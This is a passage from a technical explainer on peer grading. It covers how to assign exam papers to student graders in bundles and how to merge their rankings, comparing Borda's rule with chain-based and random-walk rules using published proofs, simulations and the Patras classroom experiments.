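When m is much larger than k², most pairs of papers are never compared, and the organisers can only try to make good use of the comparisons they get. Two graders who share two papers compare the same pair, which creates a cycle of length four in the bundle graph, from one paper to a grader, to the other paper, to the other grader and back. The *girth* of a graph is the length of its shortest cycle. Cycles in a bundle graph alternate between papers and graders, so their length is even, and a bundle graph without 4-cycles has girth at least 6. Caragiannis (2017), in *Recent Advances in Large-Scale Peer Grading*, recommends avoiding 4-cycles to get as much information as possible from small bundles, and the known accuracy guarantee for Borda's rule is also stronger without them. When graders are imperfect, though, repeating a pair does provide a second opinion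 on it.

A random assignment repeats few comparisons. Dehghan and Banihashemi (2017), in *On the Tanner Graph Cycle Distribution of Random LDPC, Random Protograph-Based LDPC*, studied the same kind of random graph because short cycles harm the decoding of error-correcting codes. They proved that the number of 4-cycles approaches a Poisson distribution as the graph grows. If every node has k edges, the mean of that distribution is (k−1)⁴/4, regardless of the number of nodes. For k = 8 this is about 600, so the exam would lose roughly 2% of its 28,000 comparisons to repeats, and an exam with 10,000 students would lose about 0.2%.

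Redrawing the assignment until it has no 4-cycles is impractical at k = 8, where the chance of success is about e^(−600). A circular design can avoid them. It places the m students in a circle in random order and uses k different offsets between 1 and m−1. Each student grades the papers of the students sitting those numbers of seats further round. The assignment is balanced, and nobody grades their own paper. If the k(k−1) differences between offsets, counted round the circle in both directions, are all distinct, no two students share more than one paper. For seven students, the offsets 1, 2 and 4 give each difference from 1 to 6 exactly once and produce the design in the table, with different labels. For 1,000 students, roughly two out of three random choices of eight offsets pass this test.

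Balance matters more than the last few repeats. Dedov compared three ways of placing 100 items in 20 blocks of ten, averaging the results over 1,000 runs:

| Design | Pairs that meet | Fewest others met by an item | Most others met by an item | Most meetings of one pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each block drawn independently | 16.7% | 0 | 43.7 | 3.1 |
| Shuffled copies cut into blocks | 17.3% | 15.4 | 18 | 2 |
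| Rows and columns of a 10 × 10 grid | 18.2% | 18 | 18 | 1 |

The designs cover almost the same share of pairs, but with independent draws some items appear in far more blocks than others. Each item has a 12% chance (0.9^20) of appearing in none of the 20 blocks, so about a dozen items are never ranked. Dedov still lists all these designs as connected, which can be true only if the check left out the missing items.

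### When the network has to be connected

Cook, Golany and colleagues (2005), in *Optimal Allocation of Proposals to Reviewers to Facilitate Effective Ranking*, describe a panel that sends three excellent proposals to reviewers A and B and four mediocre ones to C, D and E. The reviewers in each group agree completely, but no reviewer sees proposals from both sets, so the panel cannot tell how to merge the two rankings. This can easily happen when organisers match proposals to reviewers purely by expertise. Cook and colleagues choose each reviewer's proposals with an integer program that maximises the number of proposal pairs with a common reviewer, giving less credit for each additional reviewer who sees the same pair. For large panels they offer a faster heuristic.

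Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, studied how weak links between candidates affect the error in estimating their scores. They used the Plackett-Luce model, where each candidate has a hidden quality score and voters tend to rank higher-scoring candidates first. If the network splits into separate parts, the lower bound on the error of any unbiased estimate of the scores is infinite. If it is connected, the error bounds depend on the *spectral gap*, which is small when only a few comparisons link large parts of the network. Random bundles come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible assignment. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) likewise finds that sparse random networks are close to optimal, while a chain, in which each group of candidates overlaps only with the next, is clearly worse.

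Borda's rule can work without a connected network if the organisers deal out the papers at random. Suppose they split 1,026 papers into 18 separate copies of the 57-paper design. Each copy is then a random sample of the class, so a paper that comes tenth in one copy is probably about as good as a paper that comes tenth in another. Rules that build the ranking by chaining comparisons together can't link papers in different copies, and in simulations one such rule did much worse on separate copies than on a random graph. The deal must be random because, if bundles follow the order of submission and the best students submit early, a mediocre paper in a weak bundle earns as many points as an excellent one in a strong bundle.

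### A checklist for organisers

1. Close submissions before building the graph, and include only the papers that have arrived. A late paper can go to k volunteers as an extra, but then their bundles have k+1 papers and need rescaled points.
2. Choose a k that students will actually manage. Caragiannis warns that large bundles may lead frustrated students to give up or rank at random.
3. Shuffle the papers and the students before placing them in the design.
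4. Check that every grader has k different papers, that none is their own, and that every paper has k graders.
5. Count how often each pair meets. With k = 8, a random assignment should have about 600 repeats, give or take 50, and a count far outside this range suggests a programming error.
6. Start from one paper and follow the edges. If they do not reach every other paper, draw again, unless the merging rule is Borda's and the split is deliberate.
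7. Invent a true order, rank every bundle correctly, merge the ballots and compare the result with the invented order. Repeat with simulated mistakes.
8. If a grader drops out, give the whole bundle to a substitute whose own paper is not in it. This leaves the graph unchanged.
9. If there is no substitute, rank the papers by average points per ballot, not by total. When 10% of graders drop out at random, 57% of papers lose at least one of their eight ballots. Each lost ballot costs an average paper 4.5 points, which in a class of 1,000 is worth about 80 places.

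## Merging the rankings with Borda points

When the graders have finished, the organisers have m short rankings to merge into one long one, which they can do by adding up each paper's Borda points. Caragiannis and colleagues proved in their 2014 paper that, with large enough bundles, Borda orders almost all pairs correctly, however many students there are. It does this even though the scores are crude. In the exam with 1,000 papers and k = 8, only 57 different scores are possible, so many papers must tie, and a paper's score depends partly on which other papers were in its bundles.

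### The guarantee

The theorem assumes that the graders make no mistakes, that the assignment is balanced, and that the organisers place the papers in the bundle graph at random. It also requires k ≥ 3 and m ≥ 3k(k−1)+2, which is 170 papers for k = 8. The expected share of correctly ordered pairs is then at least

- 1 − O(1/k) if the bundle graph has no cycle of length four;
- 1 − O(1/√k) for any balanced bundle graph.

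Here O(1/k) means a loss of at most c/k for some constant c. Neither expression contains m, so the same k gives the same guarantee for a class of a thousand as for a class of a million. The total number of comparisons still grows in proportion to m. This is unavoidable, because *Efficient Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2013) gives a lower bound that also grows in proportion to m for any fixed expected accuracy.

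Exact recovery in a single round needs many more bundles, even with perfect graders, because every pair of papers has to share a bundle. A second round of grading reduces the number needed. In *Sorting in One and Two Rounds using t-Comparators*, Gelles, Lotker and Mallmann-Trenn (2024) proved that if the second assignment can depend on the results of the first, on the order of m^1.5/k² bundles are enough when k is below √m. The first round ranks everyone against about √m reference papers, and the second sorts the papers that fall between neighbouring reference papers. With the constants in their outline, the exam would still need several thousand bundles, but it has only 1,000 graders.

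### The expected lead of the better paper

The proof compares two papers at a time. Let K = k(k−1) be the number of times a paper appears alongside another paper, counted across all its bundles, so K = 56 when k = 8. Take the papers at true positions r and q, where r is the better position, and suppose they share λ bundles.

Each shared bundle gives the better paper one point for beating the other. In its remaining K − λ meetings, each paper is equally likely to face any of the other m−2 papers. Of these, m−r−1 are worse than the paper at r, and m−q are worse than the paper at q. Subtracting one expected score from the other gives the better paper an expected lead of

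(K − λ)·y + λ, where y = (q−r−1)/(m−2).

The number y is the proportion of the other papers that lie between the two. Since y is at most 1, the expected lead is at least Ky. In the exam, a paper's expected score is at least 11 points higher than that of a paper 200 places below it.

### Allowing for bad luck

The better paper may still lose its lead if it meets strong opponents and the other paper meets weak ones. The opponents are not independent draws, because two papers cannot occupy the same position in the ground truth, and a third paper may share bundles with both of the papers being compared. The textbook inequality that would bound the probability of losing the lead under independence therefore does not directly apply.

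Caragiannis and colleagues handle this dependence with a *Doob martingale*, a sequence of forecasts updated as information arrives. They list all the other papers that share a bundle with either of the two, at most 2K papers, or 112 in the exam. They then reveal these papers' true positions one at a time, recalculating the expected lead after each. The sequence starts at the expected lead and ends at the actual lead. It is a martingale because each forecast is the average of the possible next forecasts.

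Suppose the next paper to be revealed, z, shares a_z bundles with the better paper and b_z with the other. Revealing its position settles a_z + b_z comparisons. It also leaves one fewer position for the papers still hidden, which slightly changes where they are likely to rank. When m ≥ 3K+2, this second effect is small enough that the forecast moves by at most 2(a_z + b_z).

The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality turns these limits into a probability. If the steps of a martingale are at most c₁, c₂ and so on, it finishes t or more below its starting point with probability at most exp(−t²/(2Σc_i²)). The better paper loses its lead only if the sequence falls by the whole expected lead, and the probability of this is at most

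exp(−K²y²/(2θ)), where θ = 4·Σ(a_z + b_z)².

The structure of the bundle graph matters only through θ. The values of a_z + b_z sum to at most 2K. Without 4-cycles, no two papers share more than one bundle, so a_z + b_z is at most 2 and θ is at most 16K. In any other balanced graph, a_z + b_z can be as large as 2k, and θ is at most 16kK. Sharing several bundles is harmful because one exceptionally strong or weak opponent then affects the score several times.

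### Adding up over all pairs

The expected share of wrong pairs is the average of this probability over all pairs. At most a fraction 2/m of the pairs are any given number of places apart. Summing over the possible gaps, and replacing the sum by an integral, gives

share of wrong pairs ≤ 2/m + 2∫exp(−K²y²/(2θ)) dy ≤ 2/m + √(2πθ)/K,

where the integral runs over all positive y. Substituting θ = 16K gives a loss of about 10/√K, or roughly 10/k. Substituting θ = 16kK gives about 10/√(k−1). The term 2/m is negligible because m is larger than 3K. This proves both parts of the theorem.

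The size of the class doesn't matter because one paper's expected lead over another depends on the proportion of papers between them, not the number, and the effect of luck depends only on the bundles.

The argument above slightly shortens the published proof, which treats shared bundles separately and ends with the larger bound √(2π)·η·(k−1)/(k(k−2)²), where η is the average of √θ over all pairs of nodes. To simplify the result, Caragiannis and colleagues then enlarged this bound to 16√(3π)/k (about 49/k) without 4-cycles and to 48√(2π)/√k (about 120/√k) in general.

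These constants are far too large for practical use. With k = 8 and no 4-cycles, the stated loss is 614% of the pairs. For each version of the bound, the table shows the smallest bundle that guarantees any correctly ordered pairs and the smallest that guarantees more than the 50% a random ranking achieves.

| Version of the bound | No 4-cycles: above 0% | No 4-cycles: above 50% | Any balanced graph: above 0% | Any balanced graph: above 50% |
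|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated constants | k = 50 | k = 99 | k = 14,477 | k = 57,906 |
| Expression inside the published proof | 13 | 23 | 206 | 809 |
| Shortened version | 11 | 21 | 102 | 404 |

At k = 14,477, the theorem also requires a class of at least 629 million students. In their 2016 paper, Caragiannis and colleagues concede that the large constants make the bound "of theoretical interest only". The bound still establishes how fast the loss shrinks as k grows, and that the loss does not grow with class size.

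They also believed that random assignments, which contain some 4-cycles, lose only O(1/k), but had not proved it. For large classes, counting the 4-cycles in a random graph seems to be enough to complete the proof. The proof needs only the average of √θ, which is at most the square root of the average θ. In the exam, with about 600 repeated comparisons, the sum Σ(a_z + b_z)² averages about 123. This is below the 4K = 224 that the proof allows for a graph without 4-cycles, so a typical random assignment gets the same guarantee.

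### A simple estimate for large classes

Dropping the worst-case argument gives a much more accurate figure. In their 2016 paper, Caragiannis and colleagues assume an infinite class, in which a paper's opponents are independent, and compute the accuracy by integrating polynomials. The same assumption leads to a formula that one can work out by hand. The derivation below is not from either of their papers.

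A paper at quantile x is worse than a fraction x of the class, so each of its K opponents is worse than it with probability 1−x. Its Borda score is therefore k plus a binomial variable with K trials and success probability 1−x.

Now take a second paper that is worse by a small fraction y of the class. The expected lead is Ky, and its standard deviation is about √(2Kx(1−x)). Under the normal approximation, adding up the probability of a reversal over all gaps y gives √(x(1−x)/(πK)). The average of √(x(1−x)) over all quantiles is π/8. Multiplying by 2, because the pairs with the better paper first make up half of all ordered pairs, gives

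share of wrong pairs ≈ √π/(4√K) ≈ 0.44/√(k(k−1)),

or roughly 0.44/k. The formula predicts that Borda orders 91.9% of pairs correctly at k = 6 and 94.1% at k = 8.

With exact binomial probabilities, and ties split evenly, the share of wrong pairs becomes

½ · (2/3) · (4/5) · (6/7) · … · (2K/(2K+1)).

At k = 6, this leaves 92.01% of the pairs correct, which matches the value Caragiannis and colleagues computed. Their 1,000 simulated exams with 10,000 students averaged 92.02%.

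The proof's loss of 10/√K is about 23 times as large as this estimate. Most of the difference comes from the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, which allows every revelation to move the forecast by the largest possible amount. For papers in the middle of the class, this makes the exponent 32 times too small and the loss about 5.7 (√32) times too large. Using an exponential bound in place of the normal probability adds a factor of π. The remaining factor of 4/π comes from treating every paper as if it were in the middle, where luck matters most. For two papers 200 places apart, on either side of the median, the proof bounds the chance of reversal at 93% in a graph without 4-cycles, while the normal approximation gives 1.5%.

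### How accurate Borda is in simulations

Caragiannis and colleagues simulated error-free grading with about 1,000 papers and averaged 50 runs for each setting. They used three kinds of bundle graph. The first was a random balanced graph, and the second consisted of separate copies of the small design in which every pair of papers appears together in exactly one bundle. For the third, they divided the papers into blocks of k and gave each block to k graders, who all ranked the same papers.

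Complete blocks waste most of the graders' work. Perfect graders return the same ranking k times, so a paper's score is k times its points from a single bundle, and the paper is compared with only k−1 others. The estimate here therefore uses k−1 in place of K. The table shows the percentage of pairs that Borda ordered correctly, next to the exact form of the estimate.

| k | Estimate with K opponents | Random graph | Copies of small designs | Estimate with k−1 opponents | Complete blocks |
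|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.5 | 66.7 | 66.8 |
| 3 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 83.2 | 73.3 | 73.1 |
| 4 | 87.6 | 87.5 | 87.7 | 77.1 | 77.1 |
| 6 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 92.1 | 81.5 | 81.6 |
| 8 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.1 | 84.1 | 84.3 |
| 12 | 96.2 | 96.3 | 96.6 | 87.1 | 87.3 |

The estimate is within 0.2 percentage points of the simulations for random graphs and for complete blocks. It is slightly low for small designs at k = 12, because with only eight copies, about 12% of pairs are in the same copy, and Borda makes no mistakes on those pairs. Correcting for this gives 96.6%, as in the simulation. The same correction at k = 8 gives 94.4%, slightly more than the simulated 94.1%.

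With complete blocks, the loss is about 0.44/√(k−1), so the theorem's weaker guarantee of 1 − O(1/√k) cannot be improved to a better rate for all balanced graphs. An organiser who assigns 12 papers per student in blocks gets a less accurate ranking than one who assigns four per student using a random graph.

Random graphs and small designs perform almost equally well, so removing the last few 4-cycles gains little. Increasing k helps, but with diminishing returns. Going from four papers to eight removes more than half of the wrong pairs, and going from eight to 12 removes about another third.

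Most of the remaining mistakes involve papers that are close together in the ranking. In the exam, a median paper's score has a standard deviation of 3.7 points, and each point is worth about 18 places, so chance typically moves the paper by about 67 places. Around the median, Borda reverses two papers 50 places apart about 30% of the time, and two papers 100 places apart about 14% of the time. Scores are more reliable near the ends of the ranking, since a very good paper beats nearly every paper it is compared with. A paper a tenth of the way down the ranking typically moves by about 40 places.

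The larger simulations of Caragiannis and colleagues, with 10,000 students and k = 6, show the same pattern:

| Pairs counted | Ordered correctly |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 92.0% |
| At least 2% of the class apart | 93.6% |
| At least 5% of the class apart | 95.5% |
| At least one paper in the top half | 94.1% |
| At least one paper in the top tenth | 96.9% |

This accuracy is enough to place a student in a broad part of the class, but not to give their exact rank. The percentages stay the same in a larger class, so the displacement in places grows. With 10,000 papers and k = 8, a median paper typically moves by about 670 places.

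### Linking comparisons into chains

Borda ignores who a paper's opponents were. A rule that links comparisons into chains can use this information.

Caragiannis and colleagues tested such a rule, *random serial dictatorship* (RSD), which they named after a method for allocating houses. It goes through the bundles in random order and copies each grader's pairwise decisions, skipping any that would create a cycle with those already copied. It then adds everything that follows from them, so if a is above b and b is above c, it places a above c. Some pairs usually remain undecided. The rule picks one of these at random, orders it by tossing a coin, adds whatever follows, and repeats this until the ranking is complete.

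In the simulations with error-free graders, the percentages of correct pairs were as follows:

| k | RSD, random graph | RSD, copies of small designs | RSD, complete blocks | Borda, random graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.7 | 60.3 | 56.8 | 73.3 |
| 3 | 77.2 | 66.0 | 60.2 | 83.0 |
| 4 | 86.8 | 68.7 | 62.2 | 87.5 |
| 6 | 94.6 | 72.7 | 65.2 | 92.0 |
| 8 | 97.2 | 72.8 | 66.5 | 94.2 |
| 12 | 98.9 | 76.0 | 68.5 | 96.3 |

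RSD does badly on copies of small designs and on complete blocks because no chain can connect papers in different components, so it has to merge the components by tossing coins.

RSD orders pairs from different components correctly more than half the time, so the even chance that Caragiannis and colleagues cite cannot fully explain its poor results. With 18 copies of the 57-paper design, only 5.5% of pairs are in the same copy. If RSD ordered all of those correctly and half of the others, it would reach 52.7%, but it reached 72.8%. The coin tosses do better than chance because they must preserve the order within each copy. For example, if one block has a above b and another has c above d, enumerating every sequence of tosses shows that RSD puts a above d about 74% of the time. This bias is sensible, since a won its only comparison and d lost its only one.

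On random graphs, RSD does worse than Borda up to k = 4 and better from k = 6. This depends on when a chain exists between two papers, in which each paper is better than the next and shares a bundle with it. *A phase transition in Barak-Erdős random graphs* (Blanchard, Curien and colleagues, 2025) studies such chains in a simpler model, where n points are numbered and each pair is connected independently with probability p. The expected number of increasing paths from the first point to the last is p(1+p)^(n−2). A path becomes likely around the value of p that makes this number one, which is close to (log n − log log n)/n. When the expected number is exactly one, a path exists about 40% of the time in large graphs.

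Two papers share a bundle with probability about p = K/(m−1). For papers d places apart, the expected number of chains is roughly p(1+p)^(d−1). The next table shows the gap d at which this number reaches one, the percentage of pairs closer together than that, and the percentage of pairs each rule got wrong in the simulations.

| k | Gap with one expected chain | Pairs closer together | Wrong under RSD | Wrong under Borda |
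|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 856 places | 98% | 22.8% | 17.0% |
| 4 | 372 | 60% | 13.2% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 123 | 23% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 56 | 11% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 12 | 19 | 4% | 1.1% | 3.7% |

The calculation is rough, because comparisons in a bundle graph come in groups of k papers and are not independent, but it accounts for the pattern. At k = 4, most pairs are too close together for a chain to be likely, and RSD has to guess their order. At k = 6, fewer than a quarter are that close. From k = 3 to k = 8, the number of pairs that RSD gets wrong is about a quarter of the number in the third column.

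The gap at which we expect one chain is about log(m/K)·m/K places, so RSD's errors shrink roughly like 1/k² as bundles grow, while Borda's shrink like 1/k. Caragiannis and colleagues conjectured from simulations with k up to 25 that RSD's loss is O(1/k²). They tried to prove a guarantee using graphs in which any two papers share a bundle or have a common opponent, but such graphs need bundles that grow with the class size, so RSD's accuracy with small bundles must come from longer chains.

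The logarithm suggests that, with k fixed, RSD gets worse as the class grows. With 10,000 papers and k = 6, chains become likely only at gaps of about 1,940 places, and 35% of pairs are closer than that. If RSD misordered a quarter of those closer pairs, it would get between 8% and 9% of all pairs wrong and lose its lead over Borda. Caragiannis and colleagues write that their results were essentially identical with up to 10,000 papers, which seems to contradict this, but they do not give separate figures for RSD, and in their 2016 paper they call running it with 10,000 graders a computational challenge. Testing RSD directly on large classes would resolve the question.

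### How much information Borda leaves unused

RSD's results with k = 6 or more show that the bundles contain information Borda does not use. Mao, Weed and Rigollet (2017), in *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting*, calculated how well any rule could do in a related setting. They observe each pair independently with probability p, and the better item wins each comparison with probability at least ½ + λ, where λ now measures the reliability of the comparisons. The smallest worst-case expected number of wrong pairs is of the order of m/(pλ²). In peer grading, p is about k²/m. For a fixed λ, the share of wrong pairs would then be of the order of 1/k², even though the comparisons contain mistakes.

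The rule that achieves this rate is impractical to compute, but a fast alternative comes close. Like Borda, it starts by counting wins. When two items have very different counts, it treats their order as settled and replaces the observed results between them with the expected result, which removes much of the luck from the scores. It then recalculates the scores from fresh comparisons and repeats the process, leaving fewer doubtful pairs at each stage.

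The accuracy guarantee for this faster rule requires every comparison to be equally reliable. It also requires the number of comparisons to grow slightly faster than m, so k would have to rise slowly with the size of the class. Mao and colleagues also assume independent comparisons, whereas a grader's comparisons within a bundle have to form a ranking. Their result therefore does not show that peer grading can achieve a loss of order 1/k² with k fixed. It does suggest that a rule better than Borda would have to take the strength of a paper's opponents into account, since with error-free graders no rule that uses only the k positions a paper received can do better than Borda in a very large class.

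## Adjusting the merging rule to the graders' mistakes

Students misjudge papers, and a rule that works well on correct ballots may do badly on wrong ones. In their 2014 paper, Caragiannis and colleagues also simulated graders who make mistakes. Each student has a quality q, which determines both the rank of the student's own paper in the ground truth and how well the student grades. The student ranks the bundle by Condorcet's process with this q. At the highest noise level, q is spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, so the worst students rank at random and the best make no mistakes.

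The simulations compared Borda with RSD and with *MC4*, one of several methods that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues studied for merging web search results. MC4 is a random walk over the papers. From paper a, it picks another paper b at random and moves there if more graders put b above a than a above b. Otherwise it stays at a. The papers' order in the final ranking depends on how much time the walk spends at each of them in the long run. With 1,000 papers and k = 8, the percentages of correctly ordered pairs were as follows:

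| Range of q | Borda | RSD | MC4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 88.3 | 74.0 | 84.3 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 91.1 | 80.1 | 86.5 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 92.6 | 85.4 | 88.3 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 93.5 | 89.6 | 89.8 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 93.9 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| 1 (no mistakes) | 94.2 | 97.2 | 96.4 |

Borda was best at every noise level above zero, and also with bundles of five and twelve. At the highest noise level, an average grader reverses about 4.4 of the 28 pairs in a bundle, or 16%, yet Borda gets only 11.7% of all pairs wrong, even counting the many that nobody compared. Mistakes by different graders partly cancel when the points are added. RSD has no such protection, and because it links comparisons into chains, one bad comparison can misplace many papers. Its accuracy also varied widely from run to run.

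MC4 takes a majority vote on each pair, but in a random bundle graph most pairs that are compared at all are compared only once, so the majority is usually one grader's judgement. Its score for error-free graders is also slightly puzzling. If the walk followed the description exactly, it could only move to better papers, so it would stop at one that had lost no comparison, and most papers would tie at zero. The program presumably added random jumps or stopped the walk early.

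### Noise matrices and types

Borda beat these two rivals, but it is not necessarily the best simple rule. In *How effective can simple ordinal peer grading be?*, Caragiannis and colleagues show how to find the best rule for a given population of graders. The figures below are from the 2020 journal version, which adds a second field experiment and a rigorous proof to the 2016 paper.

A *noise matrix* describes the graders' mistakes. It is a k × k table whose entry p_ij is the probability that a grader puts the paper that is truly j-th in the bundle in position i. Every row and column adds up to one. For error-free graders, the matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrix averages over all students, so it doesn't show whether better students grade better.

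A paper's *type* is the list of the k positions it received, sorted from best to worst. With k = 6, a paper of type (1,2,2,2,2,5) came first once, second four times and fifth once. Its Borda score is 28, the same as for type (2,2,2,2,3,3). A paper of type (1,1,1,2,5,6) scores 26 and ranks below one of type (2,2,2,3,3,3), which scores 27. But the paper with three first places may be excellent and have had two careless graders.

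A *type-ordering rule* fixes an order of all possible types and ranks the papers by it, breaking ties at random. Borda is one such rule. For k = 6, it assigns only 31 different scores to the 462 types. The number of types rises to 6,435 for k = 8 and about 1.35 million for k = 12.

### Predicting the accuracy of a rule

In a very large class, two given papers almost never share a grader or an opponent, so their types are independent. The expected accuracy of any type-ordering rule then follows in a few steps:

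1. A paper at quantile x of the ground truth is truly j-th in a random bundle with probability b_j(x) = C(k−1, j−1)·x^(j−1)·(1−x)^(k−j).
2. A grader puts it in position i with probability g_i(x) = Σ p_ij·b_j(x), where the sum runs over j.
3. It receives type σ = (σ₁, …, σ_k) with probability N(σ)·g_σ₁(x)·…·g_σk(x), where N(σ) is the number of ways to distribute these positions among the k graders.
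4. For two types σ and τ, the weight W(σ, τ) is the integral, over all x < y, of the probability that the paper at x gets σ and the paper at y gets τ.
5. The share of correct pairs is twice the sum of W(σ, τ) over all pairs of types in which the rule puts σ ahead of τ, plus the sum of all W(σ, σ) for the ties.

The factor of two in the last step turns the total into a share of all pairs. The published formula omits it, although the published percentages are right.

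With bundles of two and error-free graders, the types are (1,1), (1,2) and (2,2), and a paper at quantile x gets them with probabilities (1−x)², 2x(1−x) and x². Averaged over the class, each type has probability 1/3. A paper of type (1,1) is better than one of type (1,2) with probability 4/5, and better than one of type (2,2) with probability 19/20. A paper of type (1,2) is better than one of type (2,2) with probability 4/5. Each of these three combinations makes up 2/9 of all pairs, and ties make up the other third, so the accuracy is

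(2/9)·(4/5 + 19/20 + 4/5) + (1/3)·(1/2) = 73.3%,

the same as in the simulations with k = 2.

An organiser who cares about some pairs more than others can multiply the integrand in step 4 by a function f(x, y) that weights each pair. For example, f can be zero for pairs whose ranks differ by less than 5% of the class, or for pairs without a paper from the top tenth.

### Finding the best order of the types

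The weights depend on the graders and the objective, but not on the rule. The rule only determines which of two types goes first, and σ should go ahead of τ whenever W(σ, τ) is larger than W(τ, σ). If these preferences contain no cycle, following all of them gives the best rule. If there is a cycle, as with the majorities in Condorcet's example, the best rule is the order that gives up the least total weight. Finding it is the *feedback arc set problem*, which is NP-hard in general. Computing a Kemeny ranking is a problem of the same kind.

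Cycles were rare in practice. Caragiannis and colleagues grouped together the types that were linked by cycles, since the order between groups is then forced. They tried every order inside groups of up to ten types and used Borda's order inside larger ones. In the models they built from real students, at least 448 of the 462 types were in no cycle, and no group had more than ten types. For one artificial population the largest group had 50 types, but they showed that using Borda's order there lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

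The journal version also proves that accuracy approaches the predicted value as the class grows. The proof's error bound falls below 100% only with more than 10^46 students, so it is useless for real classes. Simulations give a much better idea of the error. For one model based on real students, the theory predicts 85.70% for the best rule and 85.02% for Borda. The simulated averages were 85.76% and 85.07% with 1,000 students, and about half a percentage point above the predictions with 100.

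### Why Borda is best for error-free graders

When nobody makes mistakes, g_i(x) is simply b_i(x). Let B(σ) be the Borda score of type σ. Multiplying the k factors together gives the probability that the paper at x receives σ as

(a constant that depends on σ) · x^(k²−B(σ)) · (1−x)^(B(σ)−k).

The exponents are the numbers of comparisons the paper lost and won. Now take a better paper at x, a worse one at y, and two types σ and τ. Compare the probability that the better paper gets σ and the worse one τ with the probability that they get them the other way round. The constants cancel, and the ratio of the two probabilities is

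(y(1−x) / (x(1−y)))^(B(σ)−B(τ)).

Since x < y, the number inside the outer brackets is greater than one, so the ratio is above one exactly when σ has the higher Borda score and equals one when the scores are the same. This is true for every pair of papers, so it remains true after averaging over pairs with any weights f(x, y). Borda is therefore the best type-ordering rule for error-free graders under every objective of this form, however it breaks ties.

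RSD outperforms Borda with error-free graders, but this does not contradict the earlier result, because RSD is not a type-ordering rule. The proof fails once graders make mistakes, because g_i(x) is then a sum of several terms and the constants no longer cancel.

### The Patras experiments

To find out how students grade, Caragiannis and colleagues ran experiments in a course on computational complexity at the University of Patras, with 136 students in 2015 and 241 in 2016. They invented an exam and, for the 2015 experiment, wrote 16, 12 and 8 answers to its three questions, ranging from excellent to blank. Combining the answers gave 1,536 exam papers.

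Each student ranked a bundle of six of these papers for a bonus mark. For any two papers in a bundle, one was at least as good as the other on every question and better on at least one, so every bundle had a correct order however the questions were weighted. The students also sat a normal midterm exam, so their grading could be compared with their own marks.

In 2015, students put the best paper first 46% of the time and the worst paper last 52% of the time. In 2016 these figures rose to 62% and 66%. Counting reversed pairs in the published rankings gives an average of 4.0 out of 15 in 2015 and 2.6 in 2016. The 2016 students had access to the previous year's data and could practise, which may explain the improvement, although they were also different students. (Anyone who reuses the printed matrices should transpose them first. Their rows are the true positions and their columns the positions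 given, which is the reverse of the definition.)

The table shows the predicted accuracy with k = 6 for these students and for two artificial populations. In the Mallows population, q is spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, as in the noisiest simulations above. In the *random utility* population, q ranges from 0 to 1, and a student sees a paper's true quality with probability q and otherwise gives it a random score. The correlation column is explained below.

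| Graders | Correlation of true and given position | Borda | Best type-ordering rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 1 | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Patras 2016 | 0.73 | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| Mallows | 0.71 | 84.4% | 85.2% |
| Patras 2015 | 0.55 | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| Random utility | 0.48 | 76.8% | 77.9% |

Simulated exams with 10,000 students agreed with these predictions to within 0.1 points. The simulations allowed better students to be better graders too. The noise matrix ignores this possibility, but the close agreement shows that the simplification does little harm to the forecast.

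With real students, the best rule beat Borda by only 0.4 points in 2015 and 0.7 in 2016. When only pairs that included a paper from the top tenth counted, the gain stayed at 0.4 points for the 2015 students but rose to 1.7 for the 2016 students (91.7% for the best rule against 90.0% for Borda). In the random utility population, it rose to 3.5 points (87.1% against 83.6%).

The predictions for real students are probably too optimistic, because the papers in the experiment had a clear order. A real bundle may contain two papers of nearly equal merit, or one that is better than another on the first question but worse on the second.

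### Predicting Borda's accuracy from one number

Most of the differences in the table depend on one property of the noise matrix, the correlation ρ between a paper's true position in the bundle and the position the grader gives it. The following estimate, which is not in the published papers, extends the one for error-free graders.

If the average position a paper receives rises by ρ for each true position, a paper's expected lead over another that is worse by a fraction y of the class is ρk(k−1)y. The points from one grader have variance (k²−1)/12 over all papers, of which the papers' true quantiles account for ρ²(k−1)²/12. The rest is luck. Adding up the luck over k graders and both papers, and dividing by the lead per unit of y, gives a standard deviation s with

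s² = ((k+1)/ρ² − (k−1)) / (6k(k−1)).

Averaging the normal probability of a reversal over all pairs then gives

share of wrong pairs ≈ 0.80·s − s²/2.

For the five populations in the table, from top to bottom, the formula predicts that Borda orders 92.1%, 85.4%, 84.7%, 79.8% and 76.9% of the pairs correctly. All five predictions are within 0.4 percentage points of the full calculation. In the noisiest simulations with k = 8, ρ is about 0.76, and the formula gives 88.5%, compared with 88.3% in the simulation.

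The formula also lets an organiser compare the gain from a better rule with the gain from a larger bundle. If ρ stayed at the 2016 value, ranking seven papers instead of six would add about 1.4 points, twice as much as the best type-ordering rule adds. Ranking twelve would bring Borda to about 90.5%. However, for a fixed ρ below one, the loss shrinks like 1/√k, which is slower than the 1/k rate for error-free graders. The gain would be even smaller if students ranked larger bundles less carefully.

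### When a last place is better than a second place

The best rules can have an odd property. For the Mallows population, a paper with six first places comes top, followed by the papers with five. Among those, a sixth place from the remaining grader is best, followed by fifth, second, fourth and third. A paper with five first places therefore does better if the remaining grader puts it last rather than second.

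The noise matrix accounts for graders' mistakes. Graders put the truly best paper in a bundle last 2.5% of the time, and the second-best paper last 3.4% of the time. A last place is therefore only weak evidence that a paper was second-best rather than best, and more likely means that the grader was careless. But graders put the second-best paper second 51% of the time and the best paper second only 18% of the time, so a second place is much stronger evidence that the paper lost to a better one.

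Bayes' rule shows how small the effect is. Suppose every quantile is equally likely before grading. A paper with five first places and one other position then has the following expected place in the class, measured from the top:

| Sixth position received | Expected place in the class |
|---|---|
| 1 | top 4.3% |
| 6 | 5.7% |
| 5 | 5.9% |
| 2 | 6.0% |
| 4 | 6.3% |
| 3 | 6.5% |

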